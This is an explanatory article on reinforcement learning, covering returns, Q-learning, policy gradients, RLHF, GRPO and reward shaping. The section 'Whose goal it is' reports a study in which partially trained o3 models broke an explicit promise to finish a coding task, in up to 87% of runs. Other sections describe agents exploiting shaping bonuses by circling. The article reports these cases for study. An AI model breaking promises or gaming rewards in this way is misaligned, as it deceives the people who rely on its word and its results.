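# Reinforcement learning: learning to act from rewards and punishments, alone and in games with other players

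## What reinforcement learning is and how it differs from finding patterns in data

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions. The system tries something, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher on average. In their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore defined it as the problem facing an agent that learns "through trial-and-error interactions with a dynamic environment". Engineers have used it to build programs that play board games and control robots, and now use it to train language models to solve mathematics problems and write code.

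Much of the rest of machine learning finds patterns in data collected beforehand. In supervised learning, the data are examples paired with correct answers, such as photographs labeled with the animal each one shows, and the system learns to name the animal in a new photograph. In unsupervised learning, the examples come without answers, and the system finds structure in them, such as groups of customers with similar habits.

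The word "reinforcement" comes from psychology, though Kaelbling and colleagues caution that computer scientists use it differently. In RL, a single number represents both reward and punishment. A punishment is a negative reward, or a smaller reward than some other action would have brought.

### A game with one decision

In a very small game, a player can start by taking 2 points, which ends the game, or by waiting. Waiting brings nothing on the first two steps and 10 points on the third, when the game ends.

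The *agent* is the program that makes the choice, and the *environment* is everything that responds to it, here the rules of the game. The *state* is the situation at a given moment: the start, one step into the wait, or two steps in. Taking and waiting are the *actions*, and the points are the *reward*. One complete run of the game is an *episode*. Episodes can differ in length. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a conversation with a chatbot, where the length depends on both the program and the user. Some tasks never end, and in those cases designers usually maximise the average reward per step.

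A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. This game has only one real decision, so a policy is a single probability, such as a 30% chance of waiting. In a large task, the policy is usually a neural network that takes a description of the state and outputs a probability for each available action.

To compare policies, the designer needs one number for a whole sequence of rewards. That number is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

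$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Taking the 2 points gives a return of 2 whatever the discount factor γ is. With γ = 0.9, waiting gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the best policy is to wait. With γ = 0.4, waiting gives only 0.16 × 10 = 1.6, so the best policy is to take the 2 points. The two choices are equally good when 10γ² = 2, which is at a γ of about 0.447. Changing only the discount factor can reverse the best policy, so the designer specifies the desired behaviour through the discount factor as well as the points.

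Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the return finite when a task can go on forever, provided the rewards have a limit, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. γ can also be read as the chance that the interaction continues after each step, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to a 10% chance that it ends. In the small game, the 10 points would then have an 81% chance of still being available after two steps, so their expected value is the same 8.1. If the task's length is known in advance, a designer can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards.

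The return expected from a state is its *value*. Two steps into the wait, the value is 10. With γ = 0.9, the value one step earlier is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the value at the start, for an agent that waits, is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The agent receives no immediate reward while it waits, so reward and value can differ a great deal. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists confusing the two first among practical pitfalls. Value is also an average, so if the 10 points arrived in only half of all episodes, waiting would be worth 4.05 at the start. That is still more than 2, even though half of the episodes would end with nothing.

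Penalties go into the same sum. Suppose each of the two empty steps now has a reward of −1. At γ = 0.9 the return from waiting is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, and the agent should still wait. If each step has a reward of −4, the return falls to 0.5 and the agent should take the 2 points. A negative reward lowers the return from an action but does not forbid it, and a large enough later reward can outweigh the penalty.

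The game is also unusually simple because the agent can see exactly which state it is in. Researchers call this kind of task a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. Often the agent gets only a partial or noisy *observation* of the state. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it, so the same view of a door could come from many places, each of which may require a different move. Similarly, a negotiator can't see the other side's lowest acceptable price, which is part of the state.

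### A score instead of an answer

Supervised learning could be used for the same game if someone labelled the start with the correct action, "wait". Training would then push the system towards that answer, whatever it would have chosen by itself. An RL agent that takes the 2 points receives only the number 2, and can't tell from this whether 2 is the best available or a poor result. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), nobody tells the agent which action to take, and its only guide is feedback that evaluates what it did.

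The data differ too. In supervised learning, the dataset is normally fixed before training starts, and a wrong guess about one photograph has no effect on the next. Much of supervised learning theory relies on this, because it treats the examples as independent draws from one source. In RL, each action influences both the later states and the data the agent goes on to collect (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*). An agent that always takes the 2 points could play a million episodes without observing what waiting brings.

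Unlike a label, which comes with its example, a reward can also be delayed. The 10 points come two steps after the decision that earned them. In a longer task, hundreds of actions can precede a single reward, and some will have helped, some will have done harm and many will have made no difference. Working out which actions deserve the credit is called the *credit assignment* problem, and much of the mathematics of RL exists to deal with it.

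An agent also has to *explore*, which means trying actions that do not look best so far. If the agent takes the 2 points in its first episode and from then on repeats whatever has earned the most reward, it will never find the 10 points. If it instead has a 10% chance of waiting in each episode, the chance that it has still never waited after 50 episodes is about 0.5%. But once an agent knows the better action, it loses reward each time it tries the other one.

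Random exploration quickly stops working as tasks get longer. If a reward depends on 20 correct choices in a row, with two options each time, an agent choosing at random will succeed about once in a million episodes. Until it does, every return is zero, so training has no successful behaviour to reinforce. Language models have the same problem. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) notes that if a model almost never produces an answer that earns reward, common RL methods make no progress.

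These features do not always occur together. Murphy discusses a system that chooses which advertisement to show on a web page and receives a reward when the visitor clicks. The choice doesn't affect which page comes up next, so credit assignment is easy. But the system has to explore, because it doesn't learn whether the visitor would have clicked on a different advertisement. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", and it falls between supervised learning and full RL.

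RL differs from unsupervised learning in having a reward to maximise, though neither uses correct answers. An unsupervised program that grouped recorded episodes of the small game by similarity would probably separate the short ones from the long ones, but it would not rate either group as better.

### Predicting a master's move and winning the game

The contrast is easier to see in chess, because a designer can train the same neural network either way. In both cases the network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move.

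For supervised learning, the designer collects games by masters and labels each position with the move the master played. Training raises the probability of that move, even if it was a mistake or the master went on to lose, because training does not use the result of the game. Feedback is plentiful, with one label for each move, but it covers only positions that masters reach. If the program blunders into a kind of position that no master would allow, it may have few relevant examples to draw on.

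With RL, the program plays whole games and receives, say, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A game of 40 moves gives it only one number, which applies equally to the good moves and the bad ones, so it needs far more games to learn anything about a particular move. But it learns from positions that its own play produces, so if a weakness leads it into strange positions, it also gets experience of them.

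Training a program to predict masters' moves can lead to different play from training it to win. Suppose that in one position masters play move A 70% of the time and move B 30% of the time, and that against a given opponent A wins 50% of games and B wins 60% (ignoring draws). The best possible predictor gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. If it picks its moves with those probabilities, it wins 53% of games. Raising B's probability would make it a worse predictor. A program trained on results should move towards always playing B and winning 60%, provided it tries B often enough for the difference to show in its results. Where masters already play the best move, both kinds of training favour that move, so how much the choice of training matters has to be measured for each task.

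Developers put language models through both. Most of a model's early training is prediction: it learns to give a high probability to the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that already exists. The correct answer comes from the text itself, which is why researchers call this self-supervised learning. In the RL stage the model writes its own response, and a grader scores it. All the terms from the small game carry over. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) defines the policy as the model's distribution over the next token, so that the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over its tokens:

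$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, which training changes to raise the expected reward. The reward can be as simple as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. That paper also describes training with random rewards, which follows the same steps even though the reward no longer depends on whether the answer is right. The procedure never compares the reward with what the designer intended, so a badly chosen reward can produce behaviour that nobody wanted.

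### Whose goal it is

Textbooks often call RL "goal-directed". This accurately describes the training, which adjusts the system to increase its expected return. It does not establish what the trained system wants, or whether "wants" is a useful word for it.

Quite different policies can earn the same reward during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video-game level but learned to run to the right instead. As long as running right led to the coin, no one could tell from the score which of the two the agent had learned.

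Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that people make a related mistake about reward itself. He gave the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when it puts trash in a can. At that moment the robot's network is probably processing trash and cans, so the reward strengthens the computations that deal with those. There is no particular reason for the reward to create an interest in the button. Training may select for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argued that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward, so if the goal is the only red object around, training also favours agents that head for red objects.

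Turner's argument seems logically right, and it shows that a system trained by reward does not necessarily pursue reward. It doesn't settle whether any particular system does. Turner limited the argument to one family of algorithms, policy-gradient methods, and said that he had not analysed what changes when the training starts from a language model. That is a big gap, because a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about rewards and graders before its first RL episode.

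Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested the question on versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved partway through RL and had no safety training. They fine-tuned copies on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise in 87% of runs after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% after training on the other set. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

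What this model had learned about the grader made a large difference to its behaviour, and the difference grew over the course of training. The same upward trend appeared, at varying strengths, on some of the other tests. I don't think the result refutes Turner, who counts a system as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. Here, the model could complete the task and get the reward by breaking the promise, so it didn't have to choose between them. The experiment also does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means to something else.

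### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence support claims about RL. A proof applies to every system that meets its assumptions, such as a finite number of states that the agent visits repeatedly, but guarantees nothing about other systems. In controlled comparisons, researchers train similar systems in different ways on the same task, so they can attribute a difference in results to the training, at least for that task. Matches against people or other programs measure how strong a player is but usually don't explain why. By setting up a situation in a constructed test, like the one with the promise, researchers can show that a behaviour occurs and what triggers it, but not how common it is elsewhere. Observing systems in use gives a better idea of that, though outside observers rarely know exactly how the developer trained the system.

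## How agents learn from rewards and punishments: the mathematics

An agent that knew the value of every action could take the best one each time. RL algorithms have to learn from experience which actions to take, either by estimating those values or by adjusting the policy directly. The theory of both methods starts from the Markov decision process.

### States, values and the Bellman equation

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for that step, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The probabilities have to stay the same throughout training, but they change if another player is learning at the same time.

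Suppose an agent is in a corridor with two squares, A and B, and a goal at the end. In each square, it can move forward or back. Moving forward takes it from A to B and from B to the goal, where the episode ends. Moving back takes it from B to A, but if it tries to move back from A, it hits a wall and stays there. The agent receives +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move, and γ is 0.9.

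Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible. These values satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over the states it might lead to. Nothing in the corridor is random, so the average has one term. Going forward from B is worth 10. Going forward from A is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, even though its immediate reward is negative. Going back is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 from either square, so the best policy is to go forward from both.

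In a larger task, the Bellman equation is a system of equations with one unknown for each pair of state and action. When γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the system has exactly one solution. To see why there can't be two, suppose two tables of guesses have entries that differ by at most 10, and put each table into the right-hand side. The rewards cancel, the two maxima differ by at most 10, and a discount factor of 0.9 reduces that difference to at most 9. Repeating this step brings any two tables closer together, but it leaves a solution unchanged, so two different tables can't both be solutions. Mathematicians call such a step a contraction. Repeating it from any starting table also approximates the solution, and after 50 rounds the largest error is at most about 0.5% of what it was at the start.

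### Q-learning in a corridor

This computation requires the transition probabilities and the reward function, which an agent usually doesn't have. In 1989 Chris Watkins introduced *Q-learning*, which replaces the average over possible next states with the one that actually occurred. The agent takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$. The quantity $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is then one sample of the right-hand side, computed with the agent's current estimates. The agent moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sample:

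$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate α sets how far the agent's estimate moves. The term in brackets measures how much better or worse the step turned out than the agent had expected.

Suppose all estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent goes forward twice in each episode. In the first episode, the step from A changes its estimate to 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 0) = −0.5, because the estimates for B are still 0. The step from B then changes its estimate to 0.5 × 10 = 5. In the second episode, the sample for A is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, which is 4 above the old estimate, so the new estimate is −0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 1.5.

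| Episodes completed | Q(A, forward) | Q(B, forward) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3.63 | 8.75 |
| 5 | 6.34 | 9.69 |
| 10 | 7.90 | 9.99 |
| Limit | 8 | 10 |

The penalty affects the estimate for A immediately, but the prize does not affect it until the next episode. The prize's effect moves back one square per episode, so in a corridor of 20 squares it would not reach the start until the 20th episode.

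During that delay, a penalty can make a good action look bad. After one episode, the estimate for going forward from A is −0.5, while the estimate for going back, which the agent hasn't tried, is still 0. If the agent always picks the action with the highest estimate, it will go back next and hit the wall. The 1-point penalty lowers the estimate for going back to −0.5 too, so the agent may try forward again. But if there were no penalty for hitting the wall, the estimate for going back would stay at 0 and the agent would remain in A forever. To prevent this, designers often use an *ε-greedy* policy, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

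### When the estimates converge

The standard theorem, as given in *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026), applies to a finite, discounted Markov decision process with bounded rewards. Q-learning's estimates converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates for each pair satisfy two conditions, named after Robbins and Monro:

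$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$$

The first sum has to be infinite so that the estimate can move any distance. If the learning rate for forward from B started at 0.5 and halved on each later visit, the sum would be only 1, and the estimate would level off at about 7.1 instead of reaching 10.

The sum of the squared learning rates has to be finite so that random noise averages out. The corridor doesn't need this, because its rewards are always the same. But if the goal gave a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability, then with a constant rate of 0.5 the estimate would keep fluctuating around the correct value of 10, with a typical error of 5.8, however long training went on. A rate of 1/n on the n-th visit meets both conditions. The estimate for moving forward from B is then the average of the rewards so far, with a typical error of 0.1 after 10,000 visits.

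*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) notes that the learning rates for a state-action pair can sum to infinity only if the agent visits that pair infinitely often, since the sum grows only on those visits. An ε-greedy policy does not always guarantee this. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) explains that once the agent enters a group of states it can never leave, the episode never restarts, so the agent visits every pair outside the group only finitely many times.

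The theorem is about a limit, so by itself it doesn't give the number of episodes needed for good estimates. It also assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, so no program can store such a table for it, let alone visit every entry repeatedly.

A neural network avoids this by computing the estimates from shared parameters, so that experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar ones. The convergence theorem no longer applies, and the estimates can grow without limit. Suppose a tiny network has one parameter $w$ and outputs $w$ as the value of state X and $2w$ as the value of state Y. Every reward is 0, so the correct $w$ is 0. The agent moves from X to Y, so an update at X pulls $w$ towards $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$, which is further from 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each such update makes $w$ 8% larger, and 100 updates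 take it from 1 to about 2,200. This couldn't happen with a table, because each value would have its own entry.

The failure also depends on how often the agent trains on each state. If the episode ends after Y, an update at Y shrinks $w$ by 40%, so training on both states equally often would bring $w$ back to 0. An agent that learns from old episodes, or from someone else's, may not train on both equally often.

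Another problem is that the maximum of uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger estimate is then +1 three times out of four, and its average is +0.5. With a table, enough experience removes this error, but a network can spread it to other states. Developers usually train on random samples of stored steps and compute the targets with an older copy of the network. This makes learning more stable but doesn't restore the guarantee.

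### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and change the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected return. For a single decision the expected return is $J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, q(a)$, where $q(a)$ is the return from action $a$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, its slope is

$$\nabla J = \sum_a q(a)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[q(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\right]$$

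The expectation is over the agent's own actions, so the agent can estimate it by acting. It samples an action, observes the return, and changes θ to make that action more likely, in proportion to the return. In a longer episode, it does this for each action, using the return that followed that action. The agent does not need to know how the environment works. But because the method follows the gradient, it can stop at a policy that no small change would improve, even if a very different policy would be much better.

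In the game from the introduction, the agent either takes 2 points or waits for a return of 8.1. Suppose it has a 30% chance of waiting, and θ is the log-odds of waiting. If the agent waits, the update raises θ by 8.1 × 0.7 = 5.67. If it takes the points, the update lowers θ by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Both amounts are multiplied by the learning rate. Before that multiplication, the average change is 0.3 × 5.67 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 1.28, so the agent gradually learns to wait, even though most episodes make waiting less likely.

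Subtracting a *baseline* $b$ from every return makes learning less noisy. It leaves the average change the same because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\right] = b \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

A natural baseline is the average return, which is 3.83 here. The return from waiting is 4.27 above the baseline and raises θ by 2.99. The return from taking is 1.83 below it and raises θ by 0.55, so an episode of taking now also makes waiting more likely. The 2 points from taking are a positive reward, but they work as a punishment because they are below the average. The average change in θ is still 1.28, but the variance of the change falls from 8.3 to 1.25.

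For a longer task, the corresponding quantity is the *advantage*, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is the value of the action minus the value of the state under the current policy. Many programs train a second network, called the critic, to estimate $V$. The policy is called the actor.

### Human preferences and checkable answers

With language models, the difficulty is often to get a reward at all, because no formula measures whether a reply is helpful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score $r$ that predicts those choices:

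$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

If one reply scores 1 point higher than another, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers it. With a 2-point lead, the chance is 88%. Fitting this model is supervised learning, and RL begins only when the reward model scores new replies. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions, and a negative score does not in itself mean that a reply is bad.

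The reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those that people compared. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where KL measures how far two probability distributions are apart. The best policy for this objective multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two replies start at 50% each and one scores 1 point higher, β = 0.5 raises its probability to 88%, while β = 0.1 raises it to more than 99.99%. The size of the penalty therefore decides how far training can exploit a small difference in score, including one that is only an error of the reward model.

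RL with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program. The program might compare a final answer with the known solution or run tests on code, then return 1 or 0. This avoids the reward model's errors, but it works only for tasks that a program can check, and the reward depends only on the part of the answer that the program checks.

A common way to turn these scores into updates is group-relative scoring, best known from the algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to the same question, and their average score is the baseline. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the baseline is 0.25. The correct answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, so training makes the wrong answers less likely even though their reward was 0. Because the average includes each answer's own score, the expected update is a quarter smaller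 in a group of four, but its direction is the same.

If the designer gives wrong answers −1 instead of 0, the average becomes −0.5, and the advantages double to +1.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for each of the three wrong ones. The original form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which removes this difference. The advantages are then +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one, whether wrong answers score 0 or −1.

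When all four answers get the same score, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that is right half the time produces a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers, in 87.5% of attempts. If it is right 1% of the time, only about 4% of its groups are mixed, which is another form of the exploration problem. Credit assignment is also still crude, because every token in an answer usually gets the same advantage. A long solution with one mistake in the last line gets −0.25 on every token, including those in the correct steps, and it takes many samples to distinguish those steps from the mistake.

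### What the sign and size of a reward do

Adding the same number to every reward has no effect in these single-answer tasks, but it can matter a lot when the agent influences how long the episode lasts.

Suppose an agent can stay in an episode or leave it, and leaving gives a reward of 0. If each step gives −1, the best policy is to leave at once. If each step gives +1, the best policy is never to leave, because staying forever is worth 10 with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The designer would have to offer more than 10 for leaving to make the agent leave. In a task that never ends, adding 2 to the reward for each step would add 20 to the value of every state and leave the best policy unchanged. Here the same addition reverses the best policy, because the agent decides how many steps to stay and therefore how many times it receives the extra 2.

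For this reason, designers often use a small penalty per step to get an agent to finish quickly. But the penalty can also make giving up the best choice. Suppose a robot needs 20 steps at −1 each to reach a reward of 5, and can end the episode at any time by driving off a ledge, for a penalty of 10. Without discounting, finishing the route brings −20 + 5 = −15, while driving off the ledge immediately brings −10, so the best policy is to drive off. A robot that starts 14 steps from the reward gets −9 for finishing, so it should continue.

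The designer can fix this by raising the prize above 10, raising the penalty for the ledge above 15, or cutting the penalty per step below 0.75. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the robot should finish even with the original rewards, because the later steps count for so little that finishing gives a return of about −8.1.

### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

If the reward is many steps away, a designer may add extra rewards for progress towards it, which is called *reward shaping*. This can speed up learning a great deal, but with a simple bonus for each step in the right direction, the agent can learn to go in circles to collect the bonus repeatedly.

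*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example without discounting. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now brings +2 and a step back −1, so the agent gains 1 point from a round trip and can repeat it forever. This happened in practice in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm, whom Klassen quotes, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point".

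Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. For each step from $s$ to $s'$ the agent receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see that this keeps the best policy, add up the extra rewards over an episode that starts in $s_0$:

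$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \gamma^2\left[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\right] + \dots$$

The terms $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ cancel, then the terms in $\Phi(s_2)$, and so on. If the final state has a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same holds for an episode that never ends, as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because the last term goes to 0. The shaped return is then the original return minus $\Phi(s_0)$. Since the agent can't change where it started, every policy's return shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

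Klassen's own proof instead subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the original task's Bellman equation, which turns it into the Bellman equation of the shaped task. That equation has only one solution, so the shaped values must be $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it doesn't change the order of the actions.

The table compares the two kinds of bonus in the corridor. It lists the original values, the values after adding 6 points for each step forward, and the values after giving B a potential of 6 and every other state a potential of 0.

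| Action | Original value | With a bonus of 6 for moving forward | With a potential of 6 at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from A | 8 | 21.6 | 8 |
| Back from A | 6.2 | 18.4 | 6.2 |
| Forward from B | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Back from B | 6.2 | 18.4 | 0.2 |

With the simple bonus, going back from B is worth more than reaching the goal, so the best policy is to move between A and B forever. With the potential, the agent receives 5.4 for entering B and loses 6 for leaving it, and moving forward is still the best action in both squares.

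A simple bonus does not always cause harm. In this corridor, a bonus of 3 would not change the best policy, because circling is worthwhile only when the bonus exceeds about 5.35. Ng and colleagues showed that any addition not based on a potential can lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

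The condition on the final state matters in tasks with several endings. Suppose one exit gives a reward of 6 and another gives 5, and the designer assigns the second exit a potential of 10. At γ = 0.9 this adds 9 points for entering the second exit, and the episode ends before a later step can subtract them, so the second exit becomes the better choice. Apart from this condition, the potential can be arbitrarily inaccurate without changing which choice is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to build potentials with the help of a model that interprets images, whose judgements may be wrong.

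*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a bad potential can still slow learning. The best potential is the value of each state, here 8 for A and 10 for B. Every step forward then has a shaped reward of 0, while going back from A brings −1.8 and going back from B brings −3.8. These are the amounts by which each mistake reduces the agent's long-run reward, so an agent could learn the best policy from immediate rewards alone. A designer who knew these values would not need RL, but even a rough estimate may help. For a grid on which moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential.

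Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose Q-values start higher by Φ(s) makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping reward. In effect, a potential is a first guess, which experience then corrects. This helps explain why a wrong potential slows learning but does not change what the agent eventually learns.

The original theorem assumes the potential stays fixed. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that extends the guarantee to potentials that change during training. But if a program stores old steps together with bonuses from an earlier potential, the terms may no longer cancel. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews when the guarantees still hold with such stored data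 and with rescaled rewards.

### Penalties and hard constraints

Shaping is meant to leave the best policy unchanged, whereas designers usually add a penalty to change it. They can also impose a constraint, which limits what the agent may do, no matter how much reward it would gain by breaking the limit.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route with a return of 8 or a short route with a return of 10 but a 10% chance of hitting someone. If the penalty for a collision is $p$, the short route has an expected return of $10 - 0.1p$. The two routes are equally good when $p$ is 20. The best policy is to take the short route every time if $p$ is 19 and never to take it if $p$ is 21.

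A constraint might instead require that collisions happen in at most 5% of episodes. The best policy is then to choose the short route half the time, for an average return of 9. No penalty would make that policy better than all others, because an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that involves no chance, while a constrained one may require a random choice. The constraint also doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. If the designer doubles both returns, a penalty of 30 no longer rules out the short route, but the 5% limit still leads to the same policy.

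Programs often enforce such a limit with a penalty that they adjust during training, raising it when collisions exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. In this example, the penalty would settle around 20. The robot still has collisions while it learns. Afterwards, it still has them in up to 5% of its episodes, because the limit applies to an average.

To rule out collisions on the short route altogether, the designer has to remove that route from the robot's options. The robot then earns 8 and cannot take the short route, however large the reward. This works well when the designer can list the forbidden actions in advance, as with illegal moves in chess. Doing this for a language model is much harder, because the same word can be harmless in one reply and part of a dangerous instruction in another.

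## What a reward can express, and when maximising it goes wrong: the theorems

Penalties and constraints are two ways to turn a designer's wishes into something an agent can maximise. Some wishes can't be expressed as a reward at all, and for others the designer can easily write a reward that only approximates them.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a *scalar* reward, a single number that the agent receives at each step. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates the idea to 2004. If the hypothesis is true, a designer with a clear goal can always find a reward to match.

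Sutton and three other DeepMind researchers later proposed something stronger in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), that "intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". To minimise its hunger, for example, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location.

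Silver and colleagues grant that a designer could produce almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. They claim that a simple reward would be enough in a complicated world, because maximising it takes many abilities. In their most extreme example, an agent receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a company.

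Their main practical example is AlphaZero, which learned openings and tactics in Go from a reward for winning. They give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need in a richer world. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim so vague that it is almost meaningless, and Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argued that maximising reward does not explain knowledge, language or social intelligence. The charge of vagueness is partly justified, because if an agent fails to become intelligent, a supporter can always reply that its world was too simple or its training too short.

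Even if the claim is right, it covers only what an agent could do, not whether anyone would want the result. For example, a designer who wanted a few pebbles for a garden path would not want the company.

### When a goal fits into one number

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions under which Sutton's hypothesis holds. A goal here is a set of preferences between *histories* (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. A reward matches the goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as those preferences. Such a reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms.

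*Completeness* means that for any two options, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who can't compare justice and mercy violates it, because being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Under *independence*, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate. Under *continuity*, if they prefer the apple to the banana and the banana to chocolate, some gamble between the apple and chocolate must be exactly as good to them as the banana. A taxi passenger who would refuse any extra risk of death, however small, to arrive a minute earlier violates continuity, because no odds make the gamble and the slower ride equally good.

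John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences that satisfy these four axioms are equivalent to maximising the expected value of some number $u$, the *utility* of the whole history. A designer could then reward each step with the change in utility it causes. But that change may depend on everything that happened earlier, whereas a *Markov* reward depends only on the latest step.

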